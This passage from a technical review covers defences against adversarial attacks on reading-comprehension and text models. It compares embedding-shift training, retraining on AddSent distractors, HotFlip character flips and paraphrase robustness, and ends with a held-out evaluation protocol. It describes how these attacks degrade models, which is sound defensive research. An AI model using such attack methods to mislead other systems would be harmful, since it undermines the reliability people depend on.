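so training on the shifted vector penalises a long gradient. In the example, the penalty is 0.1 × 1.41, or about 0.14. The model can lower it only by making its output change more slowly near "moved". This works as a regulariser, meaning that it discourages the model from fitting its training examples too closely. Miyato and colleagues propose it exclusively for that purpose. They do not offer it as a defence, since an attacker presumably can't reach the embeddings.

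A flatter loss also lowers HotFlip's estimate of the damage from replacing any word, but that estimate is unreliable for swaps between real words, so the actual damage may not fall.

Random noise is a much weaker regulariser than adversarial shifts. The film reviews in Miyato and colleagues' IMDB test average 239 words, each represented by 256 numbers, which makes about 61,000 dimensions per review. A random shift in that many dimensions is nearly at a right angle to the gradient, and typically moves only about 1/247 as far along it as an adversarial shift of the same length. On IMDB, training with random shifts lowered the classifier's error rate from 7.39% to 7.20%, while adversarial shifts lowered it to 6.21%. A variant called virtual adversarial training, which penalises any change in the model's output and so needs no labels, reached 5.91% using additional unlabelled reviews. On the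 short reviews of Rotten Tomatoes, however, it raised the error rate from 17.9% to 19.1%.

Training also changed the embeddings. In the baseline model, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", but after adversarial training it was the 19th. This makes sense, because a small shift from "good" should no longer lead to a vector with the opposite meaning.

### Better ordinary scores, doubtful protection

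*Improving Machine Reading Comprehension via Adversarial Training* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2019) did the same with the question and passage embeddings in BERT. On ordinary SQuAD questions, F1 rose from 88.7 to 90.2 for the smaller BERT and from 91.4 to 92.2 for the larger one. Accuracy on RACE, the school-exam dataset, rose by 1.9 points for both.

The gains were largest on examples with many rare words. On SQuAD 2.0, F1 rose by 0.9 points for the examples with the smallest share of rare words and by 2.2 points for those with the largest. Yang and colleagues suggest that rare words have poorly trained embeddings, which the shifts help refine.

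They then tested their best SQuAD 1.1 model on AddSent. This model had also trained on shifted embeddings of unanswerable questions from SQuAD 2.0, without using the labels.

| Model | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | AddOneSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 91.4 | 61.0 | 71.1 |
| BERT-large with shifted embeddings | 92.4 | 63.5 | 72.5 |

The model gained more points on AddSent than on ordinary questions, but its AddSent score was much lower to begin with. Training closed about 12% of the gap to a perfect score on ordinary questions and only 6% on AddSent. Yang and colleagues therefore attribute most of the AddSent gain to better reading in general, and conclude that the method does little to defend against distractors.

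Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Training for Large Neural Language Models*, seem to contradict this. They shifted embeddings during pre-training, the general language training before a model learns to answer questions. AddSent F1 rose by 6.4 points for BERT-base and 3.4 for RoBERTa-large. BERT-base's ordinary SQuAD score rose by only 2.3 points, from 88.5 to 90.8, and 1.1 of those points could have come from longer training alone, which raised their control model's score by that much.

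The disagreement is smaller than it looks. By the measure Yang and colleagues used, the 2.3-point gain is 20% of BERT-base's shortfall from a perfect score on ordinary questions. The 6.4-point gain on AddSent would be a larger share of the shortfall there only if the model had started above 68, and BERT scored 52.6 and 64.58 on AddSent in the T3 and TASA experiments. The gap between scores on ordinary and distracted questions did narrow by about four points, which is a real but modest benefit.

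In this experiment, Liu and colleagues limited the shift in each number to 0.00001. The two closest tokens in BERT-tiny differ by 0.030 in at least one number, which is 3,000 times as much. They suggest that such small shifts may stay near the surface of natural data, which would help with ordinary text, but they did not test this.

### Retraining on distractors

Adding altered texts to the training data seems to be the more direct defence, but generating them takes a lot of computation. AddAny, which searches for ten damaging words, can take about 5,760 queries per example. Running it on all of the roughly 88,000 SQuAD training questions could take 500 million queries, or nearly six days at 1,000 a second, and the developer would have to repeat this as the model changed.

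Jia and Liang used a cheaper method, generating one raw AddSent distractor for each training question without paying anyone to correct the grammar. They trained BiDAF from scratch on the original and altered examples together, then tested it on AddSent and on AddSentMod, a variant that puts the distractor first instead of last and uses different fake answers, such as "Charles Babbage" in place of "Jeff Dean".

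| Test | F1 after ordinary training | F1 after training with distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 75.8 | 75.1 |
| AddSent | 34.8 | 70.4 |
| AddSentMod | 34.3 | 39.2 |

The retrained model gained 35.6 points on AddSent but only 4.9 on the variant, so about 14% of the improvement carried over. Jia and Liang concluded that it had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and reject the usual fake answers, both of which it could do without comparing the distractor with the question.

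Wang and Bansal (2018), in *Robust Machine Comprehension Models via Adversarial Training*, removed both clues. Their method, AddSentDiverse, inserts the distractor at a random position and takes the fake answer from another training question with the same type of answer. In a five-sentence passage where each sentence is equally likely to contain the answer, a model can safely skip the sixth sentence if the distractor always goes last. Random insertion gives each of the six positions a one-in-six chance of containing the answer, so a model can't tell from position which sentence to skip.

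Researchers trained a stronger model related to BiDAF on three datasets. Altered examples made up 20% of the second and third datasets.

| Training data | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent | Distractor first | Distractor at random | Distractor first, new fake answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 84.65 | 42.45 | 41.46 | 40.48 | 41.96 |
| With AddSent | 83.76 | 79.55 | 51.96 | 59.03 | 46.85 |
| With AddSentDiverse | 83.49 | 76.95 | 77.45 | 76.02 | 77.06 |

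The second row shows that moving the distractor to the front lowered the AddSent-trained model's score by 27.6 points, and changing the fake answers lowered it by another 5.1, so the model relied mostly on position. A model trained with distractors only at the front also relied on position, scoring 79.81 when they were at the front and 60.22 when they were at the end.

Training on AddSentDiverse lowered the model's score on ordinary questions by 1.2 points. Wang and Bansal recovered nearly all of that loss by marking, in the model's input, which words in the question or passage had a synonym or antonym in the other. With ordinary training, the same information raised the AddSent score by only about two points, presumably because few ordinary SQuAD questions require it.

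The final model still got about a fifth of the AddSent questions wrong. A third of those errors were answers taken from the distractor, and 64% were on questions it had already missed without one, so distractors don't explain most of the remaining errors. But every test in the table uses sentences built by AddSent's rules, so the results don't show how the model would handle a reworded question or a misleading copy of the answer sentence.

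*Adversarial Augmentation Policy Search for Domain and Cross-Lingual Generalization in Reading Comprehension* (2020) retrained RoBERTa on a mixture of distractors and other alterations. F1 on a varied distractor test rose from 45.31 to 79.44, within two points of the model's original score on unaltered SQuAD. On altered questions from NewsQA, it rose only from 36.76 to 44.99, far below the original 58.40. Performance on unaltered SQuAD fell by 2.34 points. Some kinds of change are evidently much harder to learn than others, even when a model trains on the kinds it will face.

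### Character flips compared with embedding noise

Ebrahimi and colleagues compared the two procedures using their character-level news classifier. They trained one version on shifted character embeddings, following Miyato's method, another on flips chosen by HotFlip's gradient score, and a third on flips found by querying the classifier with random character changes. They then attacked every version with HotFlip.

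| Training | Error on unaltered articles | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Shifted embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| Flips found by queries | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Flips chosen by gradient | 7.65% | 69.32% |

Training on real flips chosen by gradient protected the classifier much better than training on shifted embeddings, and also gave the lowest error on unaltered articles. However, the attack used the same kind of flip, which gave this method an advantage. A test with synonyms or added sentences might have ranked the methods differently.

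Real text isn't enough by itself either. Flips found by queries barely helped, probably because they were too weak to teach the classifier much. The best version of the classifier still failed 69% of the time for a similar reason. To save time in training, Ebrahimi and colleagues chose all the flips for an article from a single gradient, while the test-time attack used a beam search and recomputed the gradient as it went.

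### Near-perfect scores on AddSent

The highest AddSent scores in this group of studies, measured by exact match, come from Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh, who retrained two sizes of ELECTRA in January 2026. They describe the best training mixture as 80% ordinary SQuAD examples and 20% AddSent examples.

| Model | Ordinary SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | 78.16 | 53.99 |
| ELECTRA-small, retrained | 62.85 | 66.57 |
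| ELECTRA-base | 85.46 | 68.90 |
| ELECTRA-base, retrained | 89.97 | 88.43 |
| ELECTRA-base, retrained with entity loss | 90.73 | 89.89 |

The entity loss in the last row targets confusion between names, dates or places of the same type. A program finds up to five wrong candidates in the passage that have the same type as the correct answer, and training adds

$$-\log \frac{\exp(S_{\text{correct}})}{\exp(S_{\text{correct}}) + \sum_i \exp(S_i)}$$

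where $S_{\text{correct}}$ is the span score of the correct answer and $S_i$ is the score of the $i$-th wrong candidate. If the correct answer scores 9 and a single rival scores 7, this loss is 0.13. If both score 9, it is 0.69, so the model has to learn to separate them.

It is unclear how far these results reflect better reading, because Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh don't explain how they separated training from test examples. They trained on 1,779 AddSent examples, and the retrained models' AddSent scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 1,780 (88.43% is 1,574, for instance). These add up to 3,559, one fewer than the number of AddSent examples used in the TASA experiments, so Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh probably trained on one half of the examples and tested on the other.

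AddSent contains several versions of each question, so a random split can put versions of the same question in both the training and test sets. The model could then get a test question right by remembering the answer. If a question has four versions and each is assigned to training or testing with equal probability, then for any version in the test set, there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of the other three is in the training set.

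The ordinary training examples may also overlap with the test questions. The retraining used 10,570 SQuAD examples, the same number as in SQuAD's development set. Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh used that set to measure ordinary performance, and Jia and Liang took the AddSent questions from it. If these are the same 10,570 questions, the model trained on the questions in both of its tests. This possible overlap makes the small model's results look suspicious, since after retraining it did better on questions with distractors than on ordinary ones.

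The 1.46-point gain from the entity loss is also small. It amounts to 26 of 1,780 examples and, with few training runs per set-up, could be due to chance.

Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh created new kinds of distractor, including negated statements and misleading numbers, but used them only for training. Adding 715 of them lowered ELECTRA-base's AddSent score from 88.43 to 86.12. Their conclusion that developers should prefer a larger model to more varied data doesn't follow, because a test made only of AddSent examples can't measure how well a model handles anything else. They acknowledge that other attacks remain untested.

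Their illustration of an AddSent example also has a validity problem. The question is when the Eiffel Tower was built, and the recorded answer is 1889. The distractor, that Gustave Eiffel constructed the tower in 1887, is a competing answer to the same question. Training on many examples like this would teach a model to disregard relevant evidence.

### Reworded and reformatted prompts

For models that generate text, the more common worry is that users phrase the same request in different ways. In *Same Question, Different Words*, Fu and Barez (2025) tried to make models less sensitive to phrasing without writing any paraphrases. They gave Llama-2-13b-chat 100 requests, each with ten human-checked paraphrases, and compared the model's internal vectors. The vector for the paraphrase that produced the worst response tended to be further from the original request's vector, although the correlation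 between this distance and the loss of quality was only 0.36.

Their method looks for a distant vector that could still pass for a paraphrase. It inserts a shift $\delta$ into one of the model's hidden layers and solves

$$\max_\delta \lVert \delta \rVert \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lvert L_\delta - L_0 \rvert \le \varepsilon$$

where $L_0$ is the loss on the desired response without the shift and $L_\delta$ is the loss with it. Miyato's method limits the length of the shift and maximises the loss. This one limits the change in the loss and maximises the length, because a real paraphrase should not make the desired response much less probable. The model then trains with the shift in place.

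The test uses real paraphrases, so it checks whether training on vectors helps with text. A language model judged how often each response beat GPT-4's, and the table gives the rate for the worst wording of each request, averaged over all requests.

| Training | Llama-3-8b | Mistral-7b | Llama-2-13b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.44% | 0.01% | 0.04% |
| With 10,000 written paraphrases | 1.77% | 1.64% | 2.50% |
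| Fu and Barez's method | 1.99% | 1.59% | 4.01% |

The gains over ordinary fine-tuning are between about 0.5 and 4 points, and written paraphrases did about as well on two of the three models. The result for Llama-3 is particularly uncertain because Fu and Barez report 4.98% for their method, instead of 1.99%, in a separate comparison of variants on the same model and benchmark. That difference is several times larger than the gain. The gap between wordings also stayed very large, since Llama-3's rate for the best wording was 49.79%.

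In May 2026, Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, proposed a correction that doesn't require retraining the whole model. It relies on the observation that harmless changes, such as typing errors or a new layout, can push a model's outputs in a consistent direction. If $M(x)$ is one output score, the method estimates the average shift and subtracts it:

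$$M^*(x) = M(x) - b, \qquad b \approx \mathbb{E}_{\delta x}\left[M(x + \delta x) - M(x)\right]$$

Suppose a model answers "yes" when its score is above 0, and typing errors lower scores by 0.8 on average. With an average drop, a prompt that scores 0.5 when clean scores −0.3 when altered, and the answer changes to "no". Adding 0.8 restores the original score, but the same correction would raise a clean prompt's score from −0.5 to 0.3, changing a correct "no" to "yes". The main version of the method therefore uses a correction that varies with the input. It fits this correction by linear regression on clean and altered prompts, without needing the correct answers.

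Zhou and colleagues tested the method on three open models, using classification tasks where altered prompts had lowered accuracy by more than 1%. For changes of layout, it recovered an average of 93% of the lost accuracy for Qwen, 68% for Olmo and 20% for Llama, whose results varied widely from task to task. For typing errors and similar changes, it recovered 51% to 66%. Accuracy on clean prompts fell by 1% to 16% of its original value.

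Early results on written answers depend on where in the model the correction is applied. On the factual questions of TriviaQA, typing errors and similar changes had lowered Qwen's exact match score by 35.9 points. A correction in layer 8 recovered 83% of that loss, but one in layer 32 increased it by a third.

Zhou and colleagues followed good practice by testing on layouts they had not used to compute the correction. They also say that the method is for random changes. An attacker looks for the most damaging change, and subtracting the average shift does little against a change that is far from average.

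### Holding out a family of attacks

*A Survey on Measuring and Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2022) argues that training on almost any adversarial dataset should usually make a model more robust. Some evidence supports this across different kinds of change. Wu and colleagues retrained BERT-like models on artificially altered passages, and the models then handled real Wikipedia edits better, sometimes better than models trained on real edits. However, they still did worse on altered passages than on unaltered ones, and Jia and Liang's retrained model shows that a large improvement can mean little when the test resembles the training data.

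A developer who wants to claim that training made a model more robust should therefore test it on a family of attacks not used in training. The families could be added sentences, reworded questions, changed word endings, typing errors and edits to the answer sentence. AddSent with new fake answers belongs to the same family as AddSent.

1. Divide the source articles into training and test sets before altering anything, so that all versions of a question stay on the same side.
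2. Train on all the families except one, then test on the one left out. Repeat with a different family left out each time, since a single choice might happen to be easy.
3. Run any search again on the retrained model, with at least as many queries as before, since old examples (especially AddAny's) transfer poorly.
4. Check for new shortcuts. If training put distractors at the end, test passages in which the last sentence contains the answer. If it used a fixed set of fake answers, include questions for which one of them is correct.
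5. Train a control model for equally long on unaltered text and another on random edits. Repeat each run with several random seeds, because gains of one or two points are common in these studies and may not last.

The results should give the change in F1 separately for ordinary questions, new examples from the attack families used in training, and the family left out. If a model gains 30 points on the familiar attacks and 5 on the unfamiliar one, the 5-point gain is the better guide to how it will handle an attack nobody has thought of yet.
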